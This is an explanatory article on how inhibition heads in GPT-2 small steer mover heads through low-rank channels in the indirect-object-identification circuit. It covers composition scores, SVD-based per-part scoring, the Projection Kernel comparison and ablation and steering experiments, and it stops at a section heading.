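# Low-rank communication channels from inhibition heads to mover heads

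## How an attention head can change where a later head looks

GPT-2 small is a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through twelve layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Each layer has twelve attention heads followed by a feed-forward network (MLP). Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. A head in layer 9 takes the output of earlier layers as its input, so an earlier head can change which tokens it draws on.

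In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found heads in GPT-2 small that affect a later head mostly through a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. They call such a path a low-rank communication channel. In their main example, the earlier heads are "inhibition heads", whose output makes later heads attend less to certain words, and the later head is a "mover head", which copies the word it attends to into the model's prediction.

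### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. It starts as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embeddings and everything the earlier layers have added.

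*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of treating this vector as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; layers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect coordinate number 300 to mean anything by itself. The natural things to study are directions and subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin).

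A head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap. The earlier head then has no direct effect on the later one. What a head adds to a subspace stays there unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues also expected heavy competition for space in the residual stream, since a transformer has far more components that write to it than it has dimensions.

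They used "channel" for the whole stream, but Merullo and colleagues use it for the low-dimensional subspace that one particular head writes to and another reads from. The second meaning is the relevant one here.

### What one head computes

We write the stream at position $i$ as a row vector $x_i$. A head has four weight matrices. Three, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, have 768 rows and 64 columns, and turn a stream vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The fourth, $W_O$, has 64 rows and 768 columns, and turns a vector of 64 numbers back into one of 768.

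To decide how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of 64:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T}{8}$$

A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum, which gives attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. GPT-2's heads attend only backward, so $j$ runs from the first token up to $i$ itself. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back into the stream:

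$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \leq i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The four matrices only ever appear in pairs, so one can multiply them out and talk about two matrices instead, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does in the same row-vector form:

$$\mathrm{QK} = W_Q W_K^T, \qquad \mathrm{OV} = W_V W_O$$

QK sets where the head attends. OV sets what it writes when it attends there. (The name OV looks backward in this notation. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, for which the product is $W_O W_V$, and the name stuck.)

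Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with about 590,000 entries, but its rank is only 64. OV compresses its input into a value vector of 64 numbers before producing an output, and QK has the same bottleneck. Each matrix therefore has outputs that fill only a 64-dimensional subspace, and it sends a 704-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero.

### Query composition

Now suppose an earlier head adds a vector $o$ to the stream at the last position, $n$. What happens to a later head that attends from there? Leaving out the division by 8, its score for token $j$ becomes

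$$(x_n + o)\,\mathrm{QK}\,x_j^T = x_n\,\mathrm{QK}\,x_j^T + o\,\mathrm{QK}\,x_j^T$$

The first term is the old score, so the earlier head has changed the score by $o\,\mathrm{QK}\,x_j^T$. This is query composition, in which the earlier head's output changes the later head's query and therefore where the later head attends. Elhage and colleagues distinguish it from key composition, where the earlier head writes at position $j$ and changes the key there, and from value composition, where the earlier head changes what information the later head moves from a token but not where it attends.

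Because of the softmax, attention depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the later head would have split its attention equally between "John" and "Mary", ignoring all other tokens. If $o$ lowers the final score of "John" by 2 but not that of "Mary", "Mary" ends up with 88% of the attention. Lowering both scores by 2 would change nothing. So to redirect a head, $o$ has to interact differently with the keys of different tokens.

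The direction of $o$ also matters. One can split $o$ into a piece that $W_Q$ sends to zero and a piece orthogonal to every such vector. The first piece drops out of the formula whatever its length, so an early head could write a very large vector into the stream without changing the later head's attention. Only the second piece, which QK reads on its query side, can affect that attention, and it lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream.

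The formula isn't exact because it leaves out layer normalization, a step that recenters and rescales the stream before each head reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the rescaling can be folded into the neighboring weights. The rescaling depends on the vector itself, so adding $o$ changes it. This seems to be a minor problem in practice. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report that the scaling factors in a trained model vary little from one example to the next, and they treat the map from stream to attention score as approximately linear.

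The vector $o$ is itself the output of a head, a weighted sum of terms $x_k\,\mathrm{OV}$. Substituting that into the change in score gives terms of the form

$$x_k\;\mathrm{OV}_{\text{early}}\;\mathrm{QK}_{\text{late}}\;x_j^T$$

The product in the middle depends only on the trained weights, so it's the same for every prompt, even when several layers separate the two heads. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights", and they're the reason one might hope to find a channel without running the model. The composition score, which Merullo and colleagues start from, reduces the product to one number.

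### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

That number lumps together 64 dimensions of output, though, and a channel might use only a few of them. To pull them apart Merullo and colleagues use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of very simple ones. For an OV matrix:

$$\mathrm{OV} = \sum_{r=0}^{63} s_r\, u_r^T v_r$$

Here $u_r$ and $v_r$ are row vectors of length 1. The input directions $u_r$ are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions $v_r$. The singular values $s_r$ are positive numbers in decreasing order. Each term is a full 768 by 768 matrix of rank one, and it's easiest to see what it does by applying it to a stream vector $x$:

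$$x\,(s_r\, u_r^T v_r) = s_r\,(x \cdot u_r)\, v_r$$

A rank-one part takes the component of $x$ along $u_r$, multiplies it by $s_r$, and writes that much of $v_r$. Whatever the head attends to, the output is a positive or negative multiple of the fixed vector $v_r$.

Merullo and colleagues label each part by its layer, its head and its rank by singular value, all counted from 0. Head 8.10 is head 10 in layer 8, and 8.10.1 is the part of its OV matrix with the second-largest singular value. The ranking reflects how strongly the head amplifies each input direction. It doesn't depend on what later heads read, so part 0 may not be the part that affects a mover head.

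### One sentence through the circuit

The standard example of heads working together in GPT-2 small comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is indirect object identification (IOI). After the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary", not the subject, "John", which has already appeared twice.

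GPT-2 small is good at this task. Over 100,000 such prompts, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two raw scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. This test only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John", which is easier than scoring higher than every other token in the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model on the paper's own prompts. The task is still a common test case. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) looks for the smallest circuits that can do it in models with no MLPs.

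To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the prediction using a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, but replaced the output that one head sent to one later component with what that head had produced on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, the path between the two mattered. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

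Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" back to the first and write a signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. Two induction heads provide much the same signal less directly, by attending to the token just after the first "John".

In layers 7 and 8, the four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Through value composition, they copy what the duplicate-token heads wrote there to the last position. This gives the last position a pointer to the first "John", the word that the model has to avoid, even though the inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" directly.

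Still at "to", in layers 9 and 10, the mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) build their queries from a residual stream that now includes the inhibition heads' output. They attend less to "John", and "Mary" gets an average of 0.59 of their attention. Their OV matrices copy the attended name. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's residual stream vector directly through a mover head's OV matrix and decoded the result, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

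The last link is the query composition in the formula above, where the inhibition heads supply $o$. Wang and colleagues tested it by patching the paths from all four inhibition heads to the mover heads' queries, and attention to the first "John" went up again.

Attention only runs backward, so the residual stream at the first "John" and at "Mary" can't depend on anything in the second sentence. Changing the later "John" to "Mary" flips the right answer but leaves the keys at the two original names unchanged. Whatever shifts a mover head from one of those names to the other must therefore arrive through its query. The keys still have to differ in some way that the query can pick out, such as the name's identity or whether it came first or second.

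Wang and colleagues found both kinds of information in the inhibition heads' output, but position information is dominant. Makelov and colleagues describe the message as which of the two name positions to avoid, which is the first in the prompt above.

The circuit doesn't fully explain how the model does the task. Without the model's other heads, it keeps 87% of the average gap between the names. Knocking out all three mover heads reduced the full model's gap by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the worst set produced a discrepancy nearly as large as the original gap. They had no explanation for the inhibition heads' attention patterns. The evidence for the connections between heads seems stronger than the evidence for the full list of heads,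 because *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which follows signals between heads without swapping in other prompts, found broadly the same connections, though some of the 26 heads don't appear in its trace.

For the link from inhibition heads to mover heads, the sender, the receiver and the general content of the message are known. (Merullo and colleagues keep only 9.9 as the receiver, and say that the choice of mover head makes little difference.) An inhibition head can write in 64 directions and the query side of 9.9 can read from 64, so the architecture allows the message to use up to 64. But a choice between "first" and "second" could be encoded as a single number, which needs only one direction. The remaining questions are how many directions the message actually uses and whether they can be identified from the weights alone.

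## Finding the channel in the weights

Finding a channel in the weights requires a measure of how much a later head reads from what an earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score for this and used it on small attention-only models. On whole heads of GPT-2 small, the score was mostly noise. Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal by scoring a head's 64 rank-one parts separately.

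### The composition score

For query composition, the score is the size of the product of the early head's OV matrix and the later head's QK matrix, divided by the sizes of the two factors:

$$\mathrm{CS}(\mathrm{OV}, \mathrm{QK}) = \frac{\|\mathrm{OV}\,\mathrm{QK}\|_F}{\|\mathrm{OV}\|_F\,\|\mathrm{QK}\|_F}$$

"Size" means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is at most 1, and it is 0 when QK maps every possible output of the early head to zero. Value composition uses the later head's OV matrix in place of QK, and key composition uses the transpose of QK.

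It helps to open up both matrices with the SVD. The early head's OV is a sum of parts $s_r u_r^T v_r$, as before. In the same way the later head's QK is a sum of parts $t_k a_k^T b_k$, where $a_k$ is a direction the head reads on the query side, $b_k$ is the matching direction on the key side, and $t_k$ is the singular value. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, multiplies the two sums out and obtains

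$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{r,k} p_r\, q_k\, (v_r \cdot a_k)^2, \qquad p_r = \frac{s_r^2}{\sum_{r'} s_{r'}^2}, \quad q_k = \frac{t_k^2}{\sum_{k'} t_{k'}^2}$$

All these vectors have length 1, so each dot product is the cosine of the angle between a direction the early head writes and a direction the later head reads. Because the weights $p_r q_k$ add up to 1, the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines, and directions with large singular values get most of the weight.

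The score can therefore reach 1 only if both matrices have rank one. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions, with all singular values equal, each output direction matches one query direction perfectly and is at right angles to the other 63. The average squared cosine is then 1/64, so the score is 0.125. Wang proves that if either matrix is rotated at random, the expected squared score is exactly 1/768, whatever the singular values, and the square root of that is 0.036. So for heads with evenly spread singular values, complete overlap scores only about three and a half times as high as chance.

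### Why whole heads give a poor signal

Merullo and colleagues started with pairs of heads that earlier circuit analysis had connected, such as duplicate-token head 3.0 with inhibition head 7.9, and 7.9 with mover head 9.9. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than pairs of a known head and a random one.

A toy example shows how a real connection can get lost. Suppose the writer has two parts, one of size 10 that writes along $v_0$ and one of size 1 that writes along $v_1$, at right angles to $v_0$. The reader has a single part of size 1, and it reads only $v_1$:

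$$\mathrm{OV} = 10\,u_0^T v_0 + u_1^T v_1, \qquad \mathrm{QK} = v_1^T b$$

The reader doesn't read the large part, so it drops out of the product, leaving $u_1^T b$, which has size 1. But the large part still counts in the denominator, because the size of OV is $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$. The score is therefore $1/10.05$, or about 0.10, even though the reader picks up everything the smaller part writes. Making the large part ten times larger would lower the score to about 0.01 without changing the connection.

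In a real head, 63 other parts dilute the score of any one part. Suppose one part of an inhibition head scores 0.3 against the mover head and the other 63 score 0.036, the chance level. If all 64 have the same singular value, the whole head scores 0.052. That's above chance, but not by enough to notice if other heads vary by similar amounts.

The forum post *formalizing composition* discusses a better denominator, proposed by Nick Turner and Jack Strand. They sort the singular values of each matrix from largest to smallest, multiply the two lists pairwise, and take the size of the resulting list. This is a tighter upper limit on the size of the product. It fixes the odd scale, since two heads with equal singular values and identical directions now score 1 instead of 0.125. But the toy example still scores 0.10, because its sorted singular values are (10, 1) and (1, 0), which give a new denominator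 of 10. The problem remains because the score summarizes the whole writer in one number.

Comparing the whole-head score with chance doesn't identify the channel either. Wang calculated the score for all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in which the writer comes before the reader. For query composition, 61% of pairs were at least two standard deviations above what a random rotation would give, and 27% were at least two below. In a randomly initialized model of the same shape, about 2% fell on each side. Training pushes most pairs far from chance, including many with no known joint function. A pair's score therefore has to stand out from those of other trained pairs, and the inhibition heads' scores did not.

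### Scoring one part at a time

The fix that Merullo and colleagues found is simple, and for one inhibition head and the mover head 9.9 it goes like this:

1. Multiply the inhibition head's value and output weights to get its OV matrix.
2. Use the SVD to split OV into its 64 rank-one parts.
3. Put each part into the composition score in place of the whole OV matrix, and keep the mover head's QK matrix whole.
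4. Look for a part that scores far above the other parts of the same head.

In the toy example, the part of size 10 now scores 0 and the part of size 1 scores 1.

The second result might look surprising, given how weakly that part writes. The reason is that a part's singular value cancels. The size of a rank-one matrix $x^T y$ is the length of $x$ times the length of $y$, so

$$\mathrm{CS}(s\,u^T v,\ \mathrm{QK}) = \frac{\|s\,u^T (v\,\mathrm{QK})\|_F}{\|s\,u^T v\|_F\,\|\mathrm{QK}\|_F} = \frac{s\,|v\,\mathrm{QK}|}{s\,\|\mathrm{QK}\|_F} = \frac{|v\,\mathrm{QK}|}{\|\mathrm{QK}\|_F}$$

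The per-part score depends on the writer only through the output direction $v$. It doesn't include the part's reading direction $u$ or its singular value $s$. It therefore measures how strongly the mover head's queries respond to a nudge along $v$, relative to the overall size of QK, but not how large a nudge the inhibition head makes.

This form also gives the chance level. For any 768 mutually perpendicular directions, the squared lengths of $v\,\mathrm{QK}$ add up to the squared size of QK, so the squared scores add up to 1 and average 1/768. A random direction has the same average squared score, which again gives a typical score of about 0.036. The direction that QK amplifies most, $a_0$, has the highest possible score. That score equals $t_0$ divided by the size of QK, so it is close to 1 only when a single direction dominates the mover head's QK matrix.

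The squared whole-head score is the average of the squared per-part scores, weighted by the $p_r$. Splitting the head discards those weights and keeps the 64 per-part scores separate.

### The parts that stand out

In head 8.6, part 8.6.2 scores five standard deviations above the average of the head's 64 parts. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be only a little over two standard deviations above average. Part 8.6.2 also scores well above the head's whole matrix. Merullo and colleagues found one dominant part in each of the other inhibition heads, including 7.9.6 and 8.10.1.

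None of these three is part 0 of its head. Part 7.9.6 has only the seventh-largest singular value in head 7.9. Someone who split the head and looked at its strongest part, which is a natural thing to try, would have missed the part that matters for 9.9. (Removing the outlier parts generally does weaken the mover head's preference for the right name, so the score isn't just picking out a curiosity of the matrices.)

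The comparison with other parts of the same head is a better control than the 0.036 baseline, since trained heads may respond more strongly to almost any trained output direction than to a random one. Earlier work had also already identified the four inhibition heads and the mover head, so these outliers are much less likely to be chance results of searching through thousands of parts.

The method gives a similar result for value composition, with head 3.0 as the writer. Merullo and colleagues split both heads into rank-one parts and scored each part of 3.0 against part 7.9.6. For two rank-one parts, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Parts 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 were clear outliers. The researchers then ran the model on long sequences of random tokens containing some duplicates. The two directions separated duplicated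 tokens from the rest quite well, which is consistent with 3.0 being a duplicate-token head.

Key composition showed no outlier in the pair tested, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Induction heads complete repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", they attend to "B". This requires information about which token came before each position, which the previous-token head supplies.

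4.11 and 5.5 still appear to communicate, even though the divided score showed nothing special for the pair. Wang, using only whole-matrix scores, found that 4.11 was the top-ranked key-composition writer into all five of the model's induction heads. A likely explanation for the difference is the amount of information involved. "First name" or "second name" fits into one number, but the identity of the previous token has to distinguish tens of thousands of possibilities, so the signal probably uses many directions. If all 64 parts of a head score 0.1, the whole head also scores 0.1 and no part stands out, so looking for outliers can find narrow channels but will miss wide ones.

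### Splitting the writer, the reader or their product

The steps above split the inhibition head's OV matrix into components. Two other procedures use the same weights but measure different things. One splits the mover head's QK matrix instead and scores each query-side direction $a_k$ against the inhibition head's whole OV matrix. The other multiplies OV by QK first and takes the SVD of the product.

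Splitting the writer gives 64 output directions that depend only on the inhibition head and stay the same for every later head. This is convenient for experiments, because a researcher can switch off one part or set its output by hand. Splitting the reader gives directions that depend only on the mover head, so the same directions serve for every head that might write to them. Each comes with its own key-side direction $b_k$, which identifies the kind of key it matches. Work that traces signals backward from the mover head takes this approach. The SVD of the product depends on both heads. Each of its parts links something the inhibition head picks up to something the mover head matches among its keys, and the part's singular value measures the strength of that whole path.

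| Calculation | Result in the toy example |
|---|---|
| Whole matrices | 0.10 |
| Splitting the writer | 0 for the part of size 10, 1 for the part of size 1 |
| Splitting the reader | 0.10 for its only part |
| SVD of the product | one part of size 1, leading from $u_1$ to $b$ |

Splitting the reader doesn't help in the toy example because the writer's large unread part is still in the denominator. Taking the SVD of the product removes that part. It also keeps the strength of the connection, which scoring each part of the writer separately discards.

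The procedures can also give different numbers of directions for the same channel. Suppose a writer has two parts of nearly equal size, and the reader reads the direction halfway between $v_0$ and $v_1$. Splitting the writer gives two parts that each score 0.71, which looks like a two-dimensional channel. The SVD of the product gives one part, because the reader reads only one direction of the stream.

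Part 7.9.6 has a single input direction, so it receives one weighted sum of whatever 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, the two parts of head 3.0, write. Merullo and colleagues describe the duplicate-token channel as two-dimensional, which correctly describes where head 3.0 writes. Other inhibition heads might read a different mixture of the two directions, but the link to 7.9.6 needs only one direction.

As *formalizing composition* points out, when two singular values are exactly equal, the SVD determines only the plane their directions span, and any pair at right angles in that plane is equally good. Trained weights practically never produce exact ties, but when two values are nearly equal, a small change to the weights can rotate both directions a long way. An outlier part is therefore good evidence that a head writes something the reader uses, but weaker evidence that the model uses exactly the SVD direction.

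A different decomposition gives some support for the picture of one head with several outputs, only some of which the mover head reads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses the model's activations to split its weights into components. In head 8.6 it finds a component that suppresses certain names and feeds into the attention of mover head 9.6. Another component of 8.6 promotes female pronouns, but the important query-key components of 9.6 take little input from it. This resembles the toy example, though the comparison doesn't establish which of the two outputs is larger or why 9.6 uses the second so little.

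### The Projection Kernel

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) keeps heads whole instead of splitting them, and drops the singular values. For query composition, it measures the overlap between the 64-dimensional subspace that the early head's output weights can write to and the 64-dimensional subspace that the later head's query weights read from.

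To measure the overlap they use principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to 64. The Projection Kernel (PK) adds up the squared cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

PK runs from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles, to 64, when they coincide. If the two subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise at right angles, PK is the number of shared directions. If we replace each head's matrix with the projection onto its subspace, which has 64 singular values equal to 1, then PK equals (64 × the composition score)².

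Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have a PK of about $64^2/768 = 5.3$, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 under the approximation that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive. If the subspaces share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, the PK rises to about 6.2, so a one-dimensional channel would be easy to distinguish from random subspaces. But as with the composition score, real heads have to be compared with other trained heads.

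On GPT-2 small, PK is better than the composition score at identifying heads from the IOI circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by each measure and checked how consistently the top pairs were made up of 36 heads with known roles. For output-to-query pairs, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.446 for PK and 0.227 for the composition score. A random ranking should get roughly 0.25, because those 36 heads are a quarter of the model's 144, so the whole-head composition score did no better than guessing. This is consistent with the trouble Merullo and colleagues had with it. PK also did better than the composition score in two other small models.

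The two measures rank most output-to-query pairs similarly but disagree about the strongest ones. Their rank correlation is 0.885 over all pairs, but −0.251 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure. PK's twenty strongest output-to-query pairs include head 8.10 with mover head 9.6 and with two of the backup mover heads. However, the duplicate-token heads' outputs overlap little with the inhibition heads' keys, so that part of the IOI circuit is missing even from the thirty strongest pairs. The test is also lenient, because a measure can score well by ranking known heads highly, whether or not the particular pairs work together.

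Yamagiwa and colleagues argue for dropping the singular values because they let a few dominant directions outweigh the rest of the overlap. Wang keeps them because a direction that one side of an attention head reads has no effect if the other side never matches it. Such a direction has a singular value near zero in QK, so the composition score gives it almost no weight, but a measure based only on the query weights counts it in full.

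The per-part score falls between the two positions because it drops the writer's singular values but keeps the reader's. A weak part of an inhibition head can therefore score highly, but only if it writes in a direction that the mover head's queries and keys jointly respond to. The score also identifies a direction, which PK doesn't do. These properties seem to make it more useful for finding a particular one-dimensional channel, while PK looks better suited to a first survey of which heads might be connected.

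### Searching for circuits without running the model

Once a part like 7.9.6 is found, it can be used to look for other heads in the circuit. Merullo and colleagues scored earlier heads by how much they write along its input direction, and later heads by how much they read along its output direction. The scores were noisy when the researchers used the whole of head 7.9. When they used only 7.9.6, the heads of the IOI circuit stood out from the others, and they report recovering much of the circuit from the weights.

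The search shows that the known connections are visible in the weights, but it was not fully blind. The researchers started from a component they had found by already knowing that head 7.9 influences head 9.9. They also judged the result by eye, with the known circuit heads circled on the plots, and didn't set a threshold for counting how many heads outside the circuit such a search would flag. It is therefore unclear how well the search would work on a circuit nobody had mapped.

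They then took the component of each head in layers 0 to 8 that scored highest against the QK matrix of 9.9. Four heads outside the known circuit had high-scoring components: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Component 8.3.0 had the strongest connection to 9.9 of any in the model, including those of the inhibition heads.

Head 8.3 doesn't copy the token it attends to. When the researchers decoded its output into words, that token was never the top result, while for head 9.9 it always was. Head 8.3 doesn't seem to be an inhibition head either, since removing 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. However, adding the output of 8.3.0 by hand does change where 9.9 attends.

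In ordinary web text, they noticed that head 8.3 often attends to a token that could plausibly come next. They tested this with 84 pairs of short contexts that combined verbs with suitable and unsuitable nouns. For example, "pork" is a reasonable continuation of "I see the pork. I am eating" but not of "I see the pork. I am drinking". Head 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention when it suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. They suggest that head 8.3 signals which earlier words are relevant, and that head 9.9 uses this signal to select what to copy.

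The first half of that looks fairly solid, at least for simple verbs and nouns, but the second half doesn't. To test the second half, they took passages where 8.3 attends strongly to some token, added −1,000 times the unit output direction of 8.3.0 to the residual stream, and measured how strongly 9.9 attended to the same token. The average attention rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect was inconsistent across passages. One possible reason they give is that in a phrase such as "the corridor", 8.3 attends to the last word, but 9.9 would have to attend to "the" first to copy the phrase. That could hide a real effect, but the explanation needs its own test. The function of the highest-scoring connection into 9.9 is still mostly a guess.

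### What the weights leave open

Head 8.3 illustrates a limitation of every weights-only measure. Wang describes such a map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". A part with a perfect score sends nothing if the head attends to tokens whose residual stream has no component along $u$. If that component is nearly the same on every prompt, the part's output is constant and carries no message.

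As Yamagiwa and colleagues explain, the Frobenius norm equals the typical size of a matrix's output when the inputs spread evenly in all directions. Actual residual streams vary much more along some directions than others, so a direction that matters a great deal on real text can get a modest score, and one that matters little can get a high score.

The per-part score also doesn't measure whether $v$ will move the mover head's attention from one name to the other. A high score means that $v\,\mathrm{QK}$ is a long vector, but attention moves only if that vector's dot products with the residual stream at "John" and at "Mary" differ. The difference depends on what earlier layers have written at those positions, which varies with the prompt.

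The scores also depend on how one writes the weights down. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that preprocessing the weights changes composition scores substantially, even though it leaves the model's output unchanged. The per-part scores are also affected, because folding in layer normalization changes the matrix that one splits. Models with rotary position encoding have no single QK matrix to score, because a rotation that depends on the distance between two tokens sits between the query and key weights.

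Finally, a score has no sign. The singular vectors of 8.10.1 define a line in the residual stream, and the high score of 8.10.1 means that 9.9 is sensitive to movement along that line. The prompt determines which direction along the line leads away from "John", and whether the same direction would lead away from "Mary" if the names swapped places, so finding out requires running the model.

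## Testing that the channel steers the mover head

Merullo and colleagues tested the channel on IOI sentences by measuring where head 9.9 attends. Their inhibition score is 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. In the John and Mary example, a score of 1 means that all the attention goes to "Mary", −1 means that it all goes to the first "John", and 0 means that they get equal attention. The unmodified model averages about 0.7.

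### Removing parts of a head

To remove a part, they set its singular value to zero and keep the other 63. The model runs on separate value and output matrices, so they then split the edited OV matrix back into two. Let $U$ be the 768 by 64 matrix whose columns are the input directions, $V$ the 64 by 768 matrix whose rows are the output directions, and $S'$ the diagonal matrix of singular values with one entry now zero. The new weights are

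$$W_V' = U\sqrt{S'}, \qquad W_O' = \sqrt{S'}\,V$$

and their product is the old OV matrix minus one part. The edit doesn't touch the head's QK matrix, so the head chooses where to attend by the same rule as before. It just can't write along that one direction any more.

Removing the part with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the edit had little effect. Within a head, one or two parts usually accounted for most of the effect on head 9.9, and these were the parts already identified from the weights.

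Editing a main channel lowers the inhibition score by only 7% to 14%, partly because each edit changes one head while the other three still send their signals. The softmax also hides some of the change. Suppose "John" and "Mary" split all of 9.9's attention between them. An inhibition score of 0.7 then means 85% for "Mary" and 15% for "John", which requires a gap of 1.73 between their attention scores. A 14% drop takes the inhibition score to 0.60 and the gap to 1.39, so the removed part supplied about a fifth of the gap. For a 7% drop, it supplied about a tenth. If four heads contributed equally, each through a single part, each part would supply a quarter.

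They also tried the reverse, keeping only one part of each inhibition head. When they kept the four top-scoring parts out of 256, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept part 0 of each head as a control, the score fell to 0.04, even though part 0 has the largest singular value.

Under the same assumption about attention, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a gap of 0.62, or 36% of the original. This fits the removal results fairly well, since three parts that each supply 10% to 20% of the gap would together supply 30% to 60%. This is only a rough check, because the scores are averages over many sentences and head 9.9 also attends to other tokens.

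The top four parts don't seem to be the whole signal, though. More than half of the gap depends on the other 252 parts, or on something else that the edit disrupts. Removing the top four together and keeping the other 252 would show how much those can do alone.

In a related experiment, the researchers chose which token the top parts attended to in all the inhibition heads at once. When the parts attended to the second "John", head 9.9 favored "Mary". When they attended to "Mary", the score fell. What these parts send therefore depends on which token they attend to, as expected if the channel carries information.

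### Writing to the channel by hand

The edits show that 9.9 relies on the top parts, but they give little evidence about what information those parts carry. Since 8.10.1 writes only multiples of one fixed vector, any information it carries has to be in the multiple. On IOI sentences, Merullo and colleagues found that the multiple's sign depended on whether the model had to avoid the first name or the second.

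That is only a correlation, so to test whether the multiple controls head 9.9, they replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the output direction of 8.10.1 and $\alpha$ is a number they chose. They used 200 IOI sentences, 100 with the correct name first and 100 with the repeated name first.

Negative values of $\alpha$ raised the inhibition score when the repeated name came first, and lowered it when the correct name came first. Positive values did the opposite. So in both orders, a negative multiple moves 9.9 away from the first name and a positive multiple moves it away from the second. (Which side is negative is an accident of the SVD, since flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the part unchanged.)

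The query-composition formula shows why this points to a positional signal. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the residual stream vectors at the first and second names. Leaving out layer normalization, adding $\alpha v$ at the last position changes the difference between their attention scores by

$$\frac{\alpha}{8}\; v\,\mathrm{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2)^T$$

The sign of $\alpha$ determines which name head 9.9 attends to less only if the rest of this expression keeps the same sign from sentence to sentence. The repetition comes too late to affect $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the names change between sentences while $v$ stays fixed. But $x_1$ always belongs to the first name and $x_2$ to the second, so a fixed vector can distinguish them by their order.

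The residual stream must therefore contain information about each name's position that head 9.9's keys pick up, and $v$ must be a direction that responds to that information. Merullo and colleagues compare this to a pointer into an indexed list.

Wang and colleagues had already found that position dominates the inhibition heads' output, but their evidence came from swapping in activations from other prompts. This test takes the vector from the weights instead, so head 8.10's attention pattern no longer matters and no information from the sentence reaches head 9.9 through it.

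However, the other three inhibition heads still run normally, and they push the other way when $\alpha$ has the wrong sign for the sentence. The experiment shows that a large enough multiple of $v$ can outweigh them, but not that 8.10 writes multiples that large on ordinary text.

"First" could mean first in order or at a particular token position. The two meanings are hard to tell apart in a small set of sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues, who found a similar positional signal, used templates that always put the names at the same token positions, but they report that their results also hold when the templates shift.

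Merullo and colleagues repeated the scaling with random heads and with parts that don't belong to the channel. None of these gave the same control over which name 9.9 avoids. The most useful comparison is 8.3.0, the top-scoring part for 9.9. Scaling it doesn't switch 9.9 between the first and second names, so a high score isn't enough to make a part an inhibition channel.

They ran a similar experiment one step earlier in the circuit, on the channel from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads. They added vectors to the residual stream just before the inhibition heads, at one of the two names in the first clause. These vectors came from the plane spanned by the output directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. Adding or removing this duplicate signal also changed which name head 9.9 attended to less.

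This supports the idea that the plane carries a "this token is a duplicate" signal, but it's weaker evidence that the signal needs two dimensions, because the researchers only moved along a diagonal of the plane, which is a one-dimensional change. The signal was also in an unusual place, since the duplicate-token heads normally write at the second "John".

### How a patch can work through the wrong pathway

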